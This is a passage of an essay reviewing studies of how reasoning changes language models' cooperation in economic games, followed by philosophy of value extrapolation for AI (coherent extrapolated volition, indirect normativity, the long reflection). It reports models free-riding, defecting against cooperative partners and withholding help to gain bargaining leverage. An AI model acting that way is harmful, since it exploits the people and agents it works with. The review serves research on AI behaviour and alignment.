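| GPT-4o → o1 | 50% → 42% | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47% → 30% | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 49% → 28% | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% → 32% | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |
| Qwen3-30B | 50% → 10% | 100% → 0% | 64% → 0% |

Reasoning reduced cooperation in all 15 comparisons, but by widely varying amounts. In the prisoner's dilemma, it barely changed Claude's choices but completely reversed Qwen's. DeepSeek-V3 mostly defected even without reasoning.

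The dictator game is the clearest test of altruism here, because the prompts for all the games left open whether the players would meet again, so a contribution might have been strategic. For most of the models, giving fell least in that game. The reasoning model o1 still gave away 42% of its points, whereas a player who cared only about its own total would have given none. Perhaps o1 was following a norm of equality, since the dictator's partner starts with nothing, while everyone in the other two games starts with 100 points.

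Li and Shirado say that these results mirror the human pattern, but the results are closer to the claim in the 2012 paper's title than to the evidence that followed it. In the public goods game, o1 contributed 76 percentage points less often than GPT-4o, whereas the average effect of promoting intuition in people is probably only one or two points.

In a last experiment, groups of four played ten rounds. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 at first earned more than GPT-4o by keeping its points while GPT-4o contributed. But GPT-4o then contributed less, and groups with more copies of o1 earned less. So keeping its points didn't benefit even o1 over ten rounds, though Li and Shirado hadn't told the models that the game would be repeated.

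Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, studied longer games, in which seven copies of the same model played 15 rounds with 20 tokens each per round. Before contributing, each copy chose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another and a group without that option. The prompts set no goal. The four conventional models averaged between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens and never contributed five or fewer. People averaged 18.3 tokens in the experiment on which the game was based. The reasoning model o1-mini averaged 5.4 tokens and contributed five or fewer in 69% of its decisions. In one explanation, it described free-riding as the best strategy because nobody in its group could punish it.

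In the same study, however, another reasoning model, o3-mini, contributed more when set to reason more. Its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at the lowest of its three reasoning settings to 11.1 at the middle one and 12.6 at the highest. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could afford only one run at the highest setting, so the last figure is unreliable. But unlike the comparison of o1-mini with conventional models, this one varies the amount of reasoning within a single model.

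### Games in which cooperation pays

Reasoning might lower cooperation by weakening a model's tendency to help others, or by making the model better at finding the choice with the highest payoff for itself, which in most of these games is the selfish one. The two explanations make different predictions for games where cooperating also gives the model the highest payoff.

In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (October 2026) tested language models on such a game, known as a harmony game. Two cooperators get 8 points each, and two defectors get 3 each. If only one player cooperates, both get 7. A player therefore does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Three older models without reasoning (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) cooperated only about 60% of the time, often because they copied their partner's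 last move. Three newer reasoning models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2) cooperated every time.

This is good evidence that reasoning doesn't turn models against cooperation itself. It also makes the "spontaneous giving" of the older models look less like generosity, since they often failed to cooperate when cooperating required no sacrifice. But an altruist and an egoist would both cooperate in a harmony game, so the result can't show whether the newer models gave any weight to the other player's points.

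It is also unclear whether the reasoning itself made the difference, because the newer models had different training too. When de Melo and colleagues set reasoning to its minimum, the newer models still cooperated throughout, apart from one run in which Claude defected in the fifth round. None of six open-weight models (which anyone can download) cooperated every time, although at least two of them reason before answering.

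The main experiment was a 20-round prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners with different reputations and facial expressions. The reasoning models cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% of the time with partners who exploited them. *SODE* (2026) likewise found that reasoning models adapted more to their partner's behavior than conventional models did. Most of this cooperation is strategic, except in the last round, when a player can gain nothing later by cooperating. The table combines all the last rounds against generous partners.

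| Company | Older model without reasoning | Newer model with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude) | 100% | 100% |
| Google (Gemini) | 73% | 61% |
| OpenAI (GPT) | 72% | 0% |

People in an earlier experiment with the same game cooperated in 52% of these rounds. All three newer models had chosen the best option in the harmony game, so they could evidently work out payoffs. But GPT-5.2 always took the extra 2 points for defecting against a cooperative partner, and Claude never did. Claude may just have kept returning cooperation without considering that the game was about to end. Even so, being able to calculate a payoff didn't determine whether a model pursued it.

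### Reasoning switched on and off in the same model

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about the effect of reasoning itself, because it compares the same seven open-weight models with and without reasoning. Copies of a model played each other for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of continuing after each round. The researchers prompted the models to aim for the highest long-term reward and varied how many past rounds they could see.

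A model that can't see past rounds can't reward cooperation or punish defection, so cooperating with it never raises a player's payoff. In this condition, five of the seven models always or almost always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma when they answered directly, but their cooperation rates ranged from 3% to 82% when they reasoned. Once the models could see a single past round, all seven cooperated at least 99% of the time while reasoning. Reasoning thus noticeably reduced cooperation only when cooperating couldn't raise a model's payoff, as one would expect if reasoning helps a model pursue the payoff it has been told to maximise.

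The pattern did not hold with longer memories. When Llama-3.3-70B could see the last 80 rounds of a trust game, it always cooperated without reasoning but cooperated only 6.9% of the time with reasoning. Its reward, with later rounds counting for less, fell from 10.0 to 5.7. The model had been instructed to earn as much as possible in the long run, so its drop in cooperation was a miscalculation rather than successful selfishness. Liu and colleagues suggest that the written reasoning focused on past defections, which made retaliation easier to justify.

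That example is the most extreme, because they reported the game with the largest fall for each model. Their full results also include rises. In the public goods game with 80 rounds of memory, Gemma-3-12B earned 1.00 per round without reasoning, the payoff when nobody contributes, and 1.29 with reasoning, out of a possible 1.50.

The content of a model's reasoning seems to matter, as well as whether it reasons at all. Liu and colleagues gave Mistral-7B extra training on reasoning texts that considered the long-term benefits of cooperation in the public goods game. With 80 rounds of memory, its cooperation rose from 50% to almost 100% in that game and from 35% to 100% in the trust game, which the training texts hadn't covered. However, 98% of those texts ended in a decision to cooperate, so the model may have learned to cooperate rather than to think ahead.

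### One-shot games with newer models

Reasoning and conventional models can also behave alike because both defect. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models in four one-shot dilemmas, and all of them always defected, with or without reasoning. They often cooperated when they could sign contracts to pay each other depending on what they did, or let a mediator choose for them. But the models were told to pursue selfish goals, so the study shows that they can recognise when cooperation serves such a goal, and provides little evidence of what they would do without one.

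More reasoning can even support cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), models were told how similar the other player was to them. Six of the nine models never cooperated at a reported similarity of 0% and always did at 100%. A player who expects a near-copy to make the same choice has a selfish reason to cooperate, because two cooperators earn more than two defectors. Greater reasoning effort brought the models' choices closer to the paper's formal model.

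*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) gave models a shared task in which they could help one another at no loss to themselves. The reasoning model o3 still withheld help and tried to bargain, which doesn't fit the view that reasoning models simply maximise their immediate payoff. Its private notes used terms such as "leverage" and "negotiate" 373 times, and the paper attributes its behaviour to deliberate strategy rather than a misunderstanding of the task. Li and Shirado had noted that developers devised some reasoning techniques for contests such as poker, where one player's gain is another's loss, and suggested that models may apply the same approach where everyone can gain. This could explain o3's behaviour, but nobody has tested it directly, and the 2026 paper compared different models instead of switching reasoning on and off.

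### Calculating a payoff and examining one's values

Unlike a person who gives away $4, a model that gives away points loses nothing it could have spent. De Melo and colleagues told their models that points would become tickets for a $30 lottery, as they had for human players, but acknowledge that the lottery had no consequences for a model. A model may keep its points only because the word "game" suggests that it should. This problem is worst in the studies that told models to maximise their reward, but it also affects those that set no goal, because their prompts still describe points to be earned.

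Slight changes in a prompt's wording also significantly affect models' decisions, according to *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025), which therefore used several versions of each prompt. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), inducing sadness made reasoning models give more as dictators, while its effect on conventional models was weaker and less consistent. A single generosity score for a model, with or without reasoning, therefore means little unless it holds across many wordings.

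Models have probably also been trained on many discussions of the prisoner's dilemma, including textbook explanations that a rational player defects, and perhaps on the 2012 paper too. Reasoning gives a model more opportunity to recognise the game and recall the textbook answer. De Melo and colleagues disguised their game as a choice between investing in a green project and a blue one, but Li and Shirado's prompts described the standard games openly. A model that gives generously at first and selfishly after reasoning may be reproducing what people have written about cooperation, so such results can't independently confirm the social heuristics hypothesis.

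A model's first response is also not much like human intuition. Li and Shirado suggest that this response is cooperative because developers use human feedback to train models to behave in ways people approve of. If so, both the generous default and the effect of reasoning depend on companies' choices, which would help explain why Claude and GPT-5.2 behaved so differently in the last round. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), which used 38 games, also found that cooperation differed between companies' models and between model generations.

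In all these experiments, the models reasoned about which option to choose, but they were not asked to consider whether another player's interests matter as much as their own, or whether maximising points was a good aim. When GPT-4o planned to maximise its self-interest, it compared the consequences of cooperating and defecting without questioning whose interests should count. Anyone hoping to use AI to work out what people would value on reflection would need evidence about how models reason about their aims. An experiment could provide some by having a model examine what it ought to aim for before it sees a game, and comparing its choices with those the same model makes after an equally long calculation of the payoffs.

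## Proposals to act on what people would value after reflection

Before an AI could work out what people would value on reflection, its designers would have to decide what that means and why to prefer those values to the ones people have now. The usual reason is that present values may rest on ignorance, confusion or bias, and that a sufficiently powerful decision-maker could make them permanent. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an online explanation from 2016, gives the example of ancient Greeks who build an all-powerful AI and tell it to pursue glorious deaths in battle. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, raise a similar doubt about people alive today, arguing that it is far from obvious that AI should simply follow human preferences, since sociopaths and sadists have preferences too.

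Value extrapolation means acting on what people would value after idealised reflection. In the simplest case, Fred asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who wants to help Fred has good reason to give him box B. The proposals apply the same reasoning to much harder cases, in which people may be mistaken about what to want rather than where to find it.

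A proposal to act on what people would value after reflection might assume that reflection leads each person to a definite answer, that different people's answers agree, or that the answer is impartial. These assumptions are independent. A man might settle, after reflection, on the view that only his family matters. Everyone might even agree, after ideal reflection, that people should put their own families first.

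### Ideal observers and ideal advisers

Philosophers worked on this idea long before anyone thought of applying it to machines. In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed that calling an act right means, roughly, that any ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows and can vividly imagine every non-moral fact, has no personal stake or special attachments, is consistent, and is otherwise normal. Kawall, in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* (2006), stresses that in such theories the observer makes an act right by approving of it, rather than detecting that it was already right.

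One attraction of Firth's theory is that it lets people genuinely disagree about morality, as *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) argues. When two people dispute whether an act is right, they make conflicting claims about how the same kind of observer would react, instead of reporting their own feelings. But the theory requires all ideal observers to react alike. If one approved of an act and another didn't, the act wouldn't be right by Firth's definition. Firth describes an observer who is already impartial, so he doesn't have to predict that reflection makes people impartial.

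Peter Railton argued in 1986 that what is good for someone is what a fully informed and rational version of that person would want the actual person to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A better-informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids. This account doesn't require agreement between people. Two people's informed selves can recommend incompatible things, and a selfish man's informed self may also be selfish. For moral questions, Railton too builds in impartiality, by using a separate standard that counts the interests of everyone affected equally.

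Michael Smith's theory in *The Moral Problem* (1994) depends on people's desires converging if they were fully rational. In this theory, an act is right if everyone, if fully rational, would want people to do it in those circumstances. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, reports Smith's further claim that without such convergence, no claim about what people have reason to do could be true. Smith also thought there were grounds for some confidence that desires would converge. Sobel argues that Smith didn't adequately justify either claim.

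*The Intellectually Modest Criminal* points out that Smith's condition seems to require unanimity, so a single fully rational dissenter would defeat it. The philosopher Gilbert Harman had suggested a possible dissenter, a successful criminal who makes no mistake in reasoning and still has no wish to stop.

Even if everyone wanted the same things after reflection, they wouldn't necessarily be impartial. In *Convergence and the agent's point of view*, Howard (2024) finds a tension between Smith's claim that fully rational people would want the same things and his acceptance that parents have special reasons to care for their own children. Smith could try to ease the tension by saying everyone would want each parent to favour their own child, but then people would have converged on partiality. In *Rethinking The Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) revises his theory, writing that *The Moral Problem*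 was wrong about what makes people's basic desires open to criticism and looking for a better answer in the nature of agency.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed giving a superintelligent AI the goal of predicting what humanity would want under certain ideal conditions and acting where those wishes agreed. He assumed that engineers had already solved the harder problem of making such an AI pursue any goal reliably. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) also recommended theories of ideal preference for machine ethics.

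The condition that people "knew more" corrects false beliefs, as in Fred's choice of boxes. It would also remove some excuses for selfishness, because players in a dictator game could no longer avoid learning how their choice affects the recipient.

The condition that people think faster gives them more time for the same problem, and it also covers thinking more intelligently. Yudkowsky's example is a man who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but would find a simpler method if he thought for another week. The extra week improves his plan without changing his goal, but a week spent on moral arguments might change his goals too.

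The condition that people be more like the people they wish they were changes their goals directly. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve because he hates him, but has made up the justification that Steve is a danger to others. Fred believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and hopes to become someone who doesn't hate. If the AI predicts that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, it shouldn't count the murder among the things Fred wants. This condition makes people kinder only if they wish to be kinder. A man who wished he felt less pity for strangers would presumably become less kind.

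Finally, the AI would imagine people as if they "had grown up farther together". People's values depend on the people around them, so Yudkowsky didn't want to extrapolate each person in isolation. He also wanted to capture the social forces that make people nicer. The extrapolation could leave out influences that people would judge not worth including, such as ever more appealing trash television. The result therefore depends on which influences count as growing up rather than corruption.

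Yudkowsky added that the AI should extrapolate people's wishes in the way they would want it to. Those extrapolated wishes could even replace the procedure, because he meant it as a starting point and not a permanent government.

### What happens when extrapolated wishes conflict

Yudkowsky uses "coherent" to describe which wishes the AI should act on, without assuming that everyone would agree. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone might want the AI to stop a machine from turning them into paperclips, while still disagreeing about pizza toppings. The AI should then stop the machine but not intervene over toppings.

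The 2004 scheme considers how strong and clear a preference is as well as how many people hold it, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. The AI needs less agreement to prevent something than to steer people towards a particular future. It should give less weight to wishes that are hard to predict (a problem Yudkowsky calls "spread"), that contradict one another ("muddle") or that would be hard to explain to the people who supposedly have them ("distance"). By the time he published the paper, he already doubted that all these rules belonged in the starting procedure.

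If people's wishes depend on decisions they haven't yet made, the AI should keep their options open. If the wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, it should stop safely and visibly. Yudkowsky accepted that humanity might not want anything coherent and insisted that the AI must not force an answer. But he saw some reason to expect agreement, because many disputes rest on factual errors. He also argued that hatreds tend to cancel out because each group hates a different enemy, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up.

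Yudkowsky didn't assume that extrapolating people's values would give an impartial result. He considered a world in which only 20% of people care about being nice, even after extrapolation. The other 80% might agree to let anyone create conscious beings and torture them, since the 80% would lose nothing by allowing it. He called such an outcome a "real possibility". He guessed that most people do wish to be better, but he described the intuition behind this guess as worthless reasoning.

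He still refused to write a list of rights into the AI to rule out bad outcomes, because the programmers would then be imposing their own morality on everyone else. The most he would allow was a "Last Judge", a person who looks at the predicted outcome and can only approve it or switch the AI off.

Arbital's later version adds a more elaborate safeguard:

1. The AI extrapolates the wishes of everyone alive.
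2. It extrapolates the wishes of those who contributed to the project, who can only accept or reject the result.
3. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, leaving out whatever in them would disregard other people if it had unchecked power.
4. The contributors' extrapolated wishes accept or reject the new result. If they reject it, the AI shuts down.

The third step puts some concern for others into the procedure, but much less than impartiality would require. Someone who gives strangers a hundredth of the weight she gives herself might still pass. The safeguard also depends on the contributors being kinder than the majority, which people who distrust AI companies would question.

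Animals get no vote in this version. According to Arbital, people who care strongly about them should still be able to protect them, because few people would gain much from hurting animals in a world with superintelligent AI. Impartiality towards animals then depends on this minority and how they bargain with everyone else.

The bargaining rules can matter enormously. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a model in which delegates for different moral views negotiate as in a parliament. In his original version, each delegate has an equal chance of becoming dictator if the negotiations fail. Suppose 99% of delegates would create a future worth 1 to everyone, and 1% would create a hell worth −100 to everyone else. For the 99%, failing to agree is then worth

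0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01,

which is slightly worse than a future with nothing in it. They therefore have reason to give the 1% nearly everything in return for a promise not to create hell. Thomas Cederborg pointed out this problem, and in a 2023 addition to Arbital's page Yudkowsky agreed that it was more than enough reason to reject the random-dictator rule.

### Indirect normativity

Yudkowsky never specified the extrapolation precisely. Christiano (2012), an AI safety researcher, tried to do so in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. "Indirect normativity", a term he took from Bostrom, means giving an AI a procedure for finding the right goal instead of the goal itself. Christiano presented his version as the first exactly specified goal that wouldn't obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he didn't think it solved the problem of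 controlling AI.

*What is paul-boxing?* separates two ideas in the proposal. The first is to define a particular human mathematically, as the simplest model that reproduces the person's observed responses to what they see and hear. The second, which the explanation treats as more important, is to define extrapolation by what that person would do in a favourable environment. Christiano imagined a simulated person with a very powerful computer and as much time as they needed, who would eventually specify what the AI should aim for. The AI wouldn't have to run the whole simulation, because it could act on its best estimate of how the simulation would end.

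This replaces some of Yudkowsky's vaguest conditions. Nobody has to define "the people we wished we were", because the simulated person can decide whether and how to change. But the proposal works only if that person reaches an answer without going mad or falling into a trap. Different people don't have to agree, since one person could start the process, although that person might use the computer to simulate and consult others. The person also doesn't have to be impartial. If they cared only about their friends and never changed their mind, the AI's goal would favour those friends.

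*What is paul-boxing?* adds that designers don't need a perfect description of anyone's values. They could tell an AI to do whatever people want, and to ask them when the time comes. This is less fragile, but it leaves open which people to ask and what to do if they disagree.

### The long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill propose that humanity as a whole should reflect on its values. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord describes a future in which humanity first makes itself safe from extinction and other permanent disasters, then takes as long as it needs to work out what kind of future would be best, and only then starts to create it. He calls the second stage the "long reflection." People could do other things before finishing it, but they should be confident enough about the general direction before taking a step they can't reverse.

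Ord hopes the process would find the true answer to moral questions, if there is one. Failing that, he would accept whatever answer people would converge on under ideal reflection. If they wouldn't converge, he would look for the best compromise between the remaining views. So the proposal doesn't assume that people will agree, though it works better if they do. It also doesn't assume that their values will be impartial, although both philosophers favour a high degree of impartiality and clearly hope that others will come to share it.

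In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill treats the long reflection as an ideal to approximate and doubts that it will happen in full. He also notes the paradox that a society may have to make some rules permanent, such as protections for free speech, to keep people free to change their minds, and those rules are themselves a choice of values. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), he and Fin Moorhouse argue against expecting most people to converge on the right moral view, and give more attention to trade between people whose values differ.

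A long reflection would involve real people, who would know far less than Firth's observer and could lie to or bully one another. The evidence from classrooms and discussion groups is therefore more directly relevant to this proposal than to the others.

| Proposal | Who reflects | Conditions | If people disagree | Source of any impartiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firth's ideal observer | An imaginary observer | Full non-moral knowledge, vivid imagination, no personal stake | If ideal observers differ about an act, it isn't right | Part of the observer's description |
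| Railton's ideal adviser | An improved version of each person | Full information, no errors in reasoning | Each person has their own good | A separate moral standard |
| Smith's 1994 theory | Everyone | Full rationality | No truths about what people have reason to do | Whatever everyone would want |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (Yudkowsky) | A prediction of everyone alive | More knowledge, better thinking, closeness to their own ideals, growing up together | The AI acts only where wishes cohere, and otherwise waits or stops | People's wish to be better, if they have it |
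| Indirect normativity (Christiano) | A simulated person, perhaps with others | A powerful computer and ample time | The simulated person decides what to do | The person's own conclusions |
| Long reflection (Ord and MacAskill) | Real people, over generations | Safety from catastrophe, open debate | They seek a compromise | Argument and bargaining |

### Objections to the idealised self

All these proposals except the long reflection rely on an imaginary person or group, and philosophers have questioned whether the idea of such a person makes sense. In a 1994 paper on full-information theories of well-being, Sobel argued that an adviser of this kind would need to know what each possible life is like from the inside. But living one life changes how the next one seems, so someone who has spent decades as a soldier won't experience a monk's life as a monk does. The adviser could forget each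 life before starting another, but she would then have to remember them all at once to compare them, and it isn't clear what attitude she would have toward them.

Sobel also worried that an adviser with vastly greater abilities might pity the original person so much that she would recommend death. A reader commenting on Arbital suggested limiting the adviser to knowledge and skills that the original person could acquire with enough time. She would then see the original person as misinformed rather than hopeless, and would know how to improve things. The restriction is sensible, but it gives up on full information, because nobody could learn everything in any ordinary way.

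Connie Rosati raised a related objection in 1995, that some experiences may be available only to people with a certain character, so no single person could understand them all. For example, someone might need a trusting nature to know what lifelong religious faith is like, and a sceptical one to know what life without faith is like. And if taking in every perspective completely changed a woman's character, it would be unclear why she should defer to the person she would become. Yudkowsky's approach partly answers this, because the AI would predict a range of possible selves and act only on what they had in common. But if they had little in common, the AI would have little to act on.

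In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagined an idealised version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. "Galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. He can't explain why to the present Joe, and he admits that the patterns probably aren't conscious. The present Joe would rather create a world of happy puppies. If something is valuable only because an idealised self would want it, Joe has no independent standard for judging whether idealisation has improved or ruined his values.

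The 2004 proposal partly addresses this worry by giving less influence to wishes that people can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks that if our distant future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for incomprehensible reasons, the AI shouldn't fill people's lives with cheesecake, though it might stop anyone from destroying what already exists. Christiano's proposal can start with an ordinary human mind, and the long reflection starts with real people. But those people might also choose to become something alien along the way.

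Carlsmith's deeper objection is that it is hard to say how to choose the method of idealisation. Full information can't settle the matter, because a person who knows all the facts may still have to decide between conflicting desires. Her present opinions about how to reflect may also conflict or be mistaken. Asking her idealised self which method to use is circular, and many methods would produce a self who endorses them, just as a brainwashed person might sincerely approve of the brainwashing.

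He considers two replies. One is that most reasonable methods might give the same result. The other is that they might differ but still agree on a good deal, so that a person could learn, for instance, that hardly any of her plausible idealised selves would want to torture cats. Partial agreement of this kind would be enough to identify some mistakes. It supports treating idealised selves as advisers, whose opinions a person can weigh, more than letting them define what is valuable. It would also be enough for an AI that acts only on widely shared wishes, but not for one that has to choose a single best future.

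The method used to idealise someone's values can determine whether she stays altruistic. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. If her idealised self reads it, she may end up caring only about herself and regard this as an insight. If not, her altruism survives because the designers left the novel out. Yudkowsky would let people's own wishes determine what the extrapolation takes into account, but the altruist would probably want the novel left out before reading it and be glad she had read it afterwards.

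## Would idealised reflection lead to impartial values?

In Carlsmith's example, a novel turns altruists into egoists. Many people expect careful thought to do the opposite. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill report that a surprising number of their early readers trusted reflection even in a world dictator. Under the right conditions, these readers thought, a dictator would have a good chance of working out what makes the future valuable and then pursuing it. If they are right, it hardly matters whose values an AI extrapolates. The case for such optimism rests on four claims:

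1. Idealised reflection removes errors of fact and logic.
2. Selfishness and partiality depend on such errors.
3. People act on their corrected judgements.
4. People who start with different values end with the same ones.

If all four claims are true, everyone would end up with the same impartial values and act on them. The claim that people would converge doesn't follow from the others, because two people who count everyone equally can still disagree about what is good for people.

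### Errors of fact and logic

Idealised reflection removes mistakes almost by definition, so it would settle many disputes that look like disagreements about values. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences.

But the mistakes have to be ordinary ones, because counting indifference to strangers as a mistake in itself would assume the argument's conclusion.

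Some partiality rests on ordinary mistakes. For example, a man may give nothing to people abroad because he wrongly believes that officials steal all the aid, and full information would remove that reason. But the argument requires the much stronger claim that nobody who had corrected all her mistakes would still favour herself, her family or her country.

### The point of view of the universe

The classic argument that reflection leads to impartial values is in Henry Sidgwick's *The Methods of Ethics* (1907). Sidgwick begins with prudence. The timing of a pain is no reason in itself to care about it more or less, so a sensible person aims at what is good for her over her whole life. He then extends this reasoning from moments to people. Just as we can add up the good in one life, we can add up the good in all lives, and from "the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe" nobody's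 good matters more than anyone else's. Sidgwick concludes that a rational person should aim at good in general, not just her own. She should therefore care about another person's good as much as hers, unless it is smaller or she is less able to bring it about.

This allows a good deal of favouritism in practice, because Sidgwick thought people usually do the most good by looking after a limited number of others close to them. A mother can feed her own child first on impartial grounds, since she knows what he needs and is there to give it.

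On Sidgwick's account, an egoist who says that his happiness is good from the point of view of the universe has no basis for denying that other people's equal happiness is just as good. But he may say only that his happiness is what *he* ought to aim at. Sidgwick concedes that no argument can then move him, although an appeal to his sympathies might. Sidgwick considered the distinction between one person and another "real and fundamental", and saw no way to prove that it shouldn't determine what a person ultimately aims at. He accepted both that people should aim at the general good and that it is irrational for anyone to sacrifice their own happiness. Philosophers call this conflict the dualism of practical reason.

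Sidgwick considered whether sympathy could remove the conflict between duty and self-interest by making other people's happiness part of one's own. He thought most people would be happier if they cared more about others, but that duty would still sometimes be against their interests. For example, it may require a woman to risk her life for strangers she hardly feels for. And because sympathy is strongest for a few people, developing it may make her more inclined to put her family before everyone else.

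He did have a reply to the egoist. Someone who asks why he should give up his own happiness for another person's can equally ask why he should give up a pleasure now for a greater one later. If it doesn't matter when a pain occurs, the argument goes, it shouldn't matter who feels it. Derek Parfit later developed this argument but came to think it wasn't decisive, according to *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism* (Singer and de Lazari-Radek, 2016). The egoist can answer that the later pain will still be his.

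Parfit also imagined a shipwreck in which someone can save either her own life or the life of a stranger who has longer to live. He thought she would have a weak moral reason to save the stranger and a strong self-interested reason to save herself. Singer and de Lazari-Radek reply that the self-interested reason looks stronger only from her own standpoint, since the stranger has more years to lose. Parfit answers that this is the standpoint she actually has. Neither side is mistaken about the facts of the shipwreck, so more facts wouldn't settle their disagreement.

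Sidgwick also thought that the more reflective people are, the more they rely on abstract principles instead of reactions to single cases (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick*). That should favour impartiality, because "everyone counts equally" is simpler than a list of exceptions. But the philosophers whom Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested seemed to choose principles that fitted the verdicts they had just given, so people can rely on principles that they got from their reactions to cases.

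### The escalator of reason

In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Singer explained how reasoning might lead people from partiality to impartiality. He compared reasoning to an escalator, because someone who steps onto it can't tell in advance where it will take her. A woman who defends her conduct to her neighbours has to give reasons they could accept, so she can't just say it benefits her. Once she agrees that her interests count for no more than her neighbours', she can ask why her village should count for more than the next one. She can then ask the same about her country and her species.

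But she can also stop at the village, by saying that every village may look after its own. Sidgwick's principle of fairness allows this. It forbids A to treat B in a way that would be wrong for B to treat A, unless some difference between them or their circumstances justifies it. A father who feeds his own child first can accept that every other father may do the same, so he can be partial to his child while applying one rule to everybody.

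De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, try to rule out such answers with an argument about evolution. It has four steps:

1. If a process would have led people to hold a belief whether or not it was true, learning this undermines their justification for it.
2. Evolution favours people who put themselves, their relatives and those who can repay them first, whether or not these people really matter more.
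3. Caring equally about strangers usually makes people less likely to pass on their genes, so evolution doesn't directly explain why anyone believes in it.
4. A better explanation is that people evolved the ability to reason because it solved practical problems, and then used it to discover truths that don't help them survive.

If the argument works, people who reflect on where their beliefs come from should lose confidence in partiality but not in universal benevolence. Four years later, Singer and de Lazari-Radek called the argument "persuasive but not decisive".

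Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, which has the same title as the earlier paper, objects that evolution wouldn't have produced egoism either. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane joked that he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins. His genes might favour that, but an egoist wouldn't do it. Singer and de Lazari-Radek answer that looking after oneself usually helps one to reproduce, while making sacrifices for strangers seldom does. But Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, points out that universal benevolence also gives people a reason to look after themselves. The egoist differs in believing that he has no reason to do anything else, and it is far less obvious how evolution would explain that belief.

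Kahane's main objection is that the argument undermines too much. Evolution explains the belief that pain is bad at least as easily as it explains partiality, since animals indifferent to pain would have left few descendants. If the explanation discredits partiality, it also discredits the belief that suffering is bad, and universal benevolence becomes a duty to promote everyone's good equally with no account of what that good is. Singer and de Lazari-Radek could reply that pain is obviously bad on reflection, wherever the belief came from, but parents can say the same about their duties to their children.

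*Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain* (Bramble 2017) defends Singer and de Lazari-Radek by suggesting that animals may have hated pain from the start because it really is bad, and that evolution then favoured those that happened to feel it when injured. But it is at least as likely that pain and the hatred of it evolved together, as a simple general warning against injury. Bramble replies that pain seems to deserve hatred in a way that an arbitrary warning signal wouldn't. But creatures that had evolved to avoid pain would probably have that impression whether or not it was accurate.

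The argument is also weak as a prediction of what people would want. It shows at most that some beliefs lack justification, and many people's partiality doesn't depend on a belief. A mother may favour her daughter because she loves her, not because she believes her daughter objectively matters more than other children. She could learn how evolution gave her that love, and correct every false belief she has, without loving her daughter less. Kahane adds that strict impartiality is very hard to defend if moral truths depend on people's own attitudes, which are also the starting point for value extrapolation.

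Reflection has moved at least one philosopher towards impartiality. Crisp defended a form of Sidgwick's dualism in 2006 but now doubts that self-interest is rational. He imagines one planet whose inhabitants waste good things for no reason, and another whose inhabitants give no special weight to their own good. The first group seems less rational to him than the second. He also finds egoism less secure because it relies on a self that lasts through time, and there may be nothing more to a person than a series of experiences. He notes that an egoist could accept this and try to make his own series go well. Crisp still isn't certain of impartiality, because he thinks that when equally able philosophers disagree, each should suspend judgement.

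### Coherent egoists and eccentrics

Suppose a man knows every relevant fact, reasons perfectly and wants only his own happiness. He knows how bad hunger is for the people who suffer it, but to be moved by this he would need some concern for them, or at least a wish to be fair, and he has neither. Vividly imagining starvation would probably lead most people to care, but that is a fact about human psychology rather than logic. It may also make people more partial, as when a parent imagines her own child starving.

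The philosopher Sharon Street calls people with strange but perfectly consistent values "ideally coherent eccentrics" (reader's comment on exapologist 2013). One example is an ideal Caligula, a tyrant whose desire to torture people fits with all his other values. Another, from Parfit, is a man who cares about his future in the normal way except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. In her 2009 paper on such people, Street argues for what the subtitle calls "the contingency of what matters". On this view, what a person has reason to do depends on the values she starts with, so an eccentric who has corrected all his mistakes may have no reason to change.

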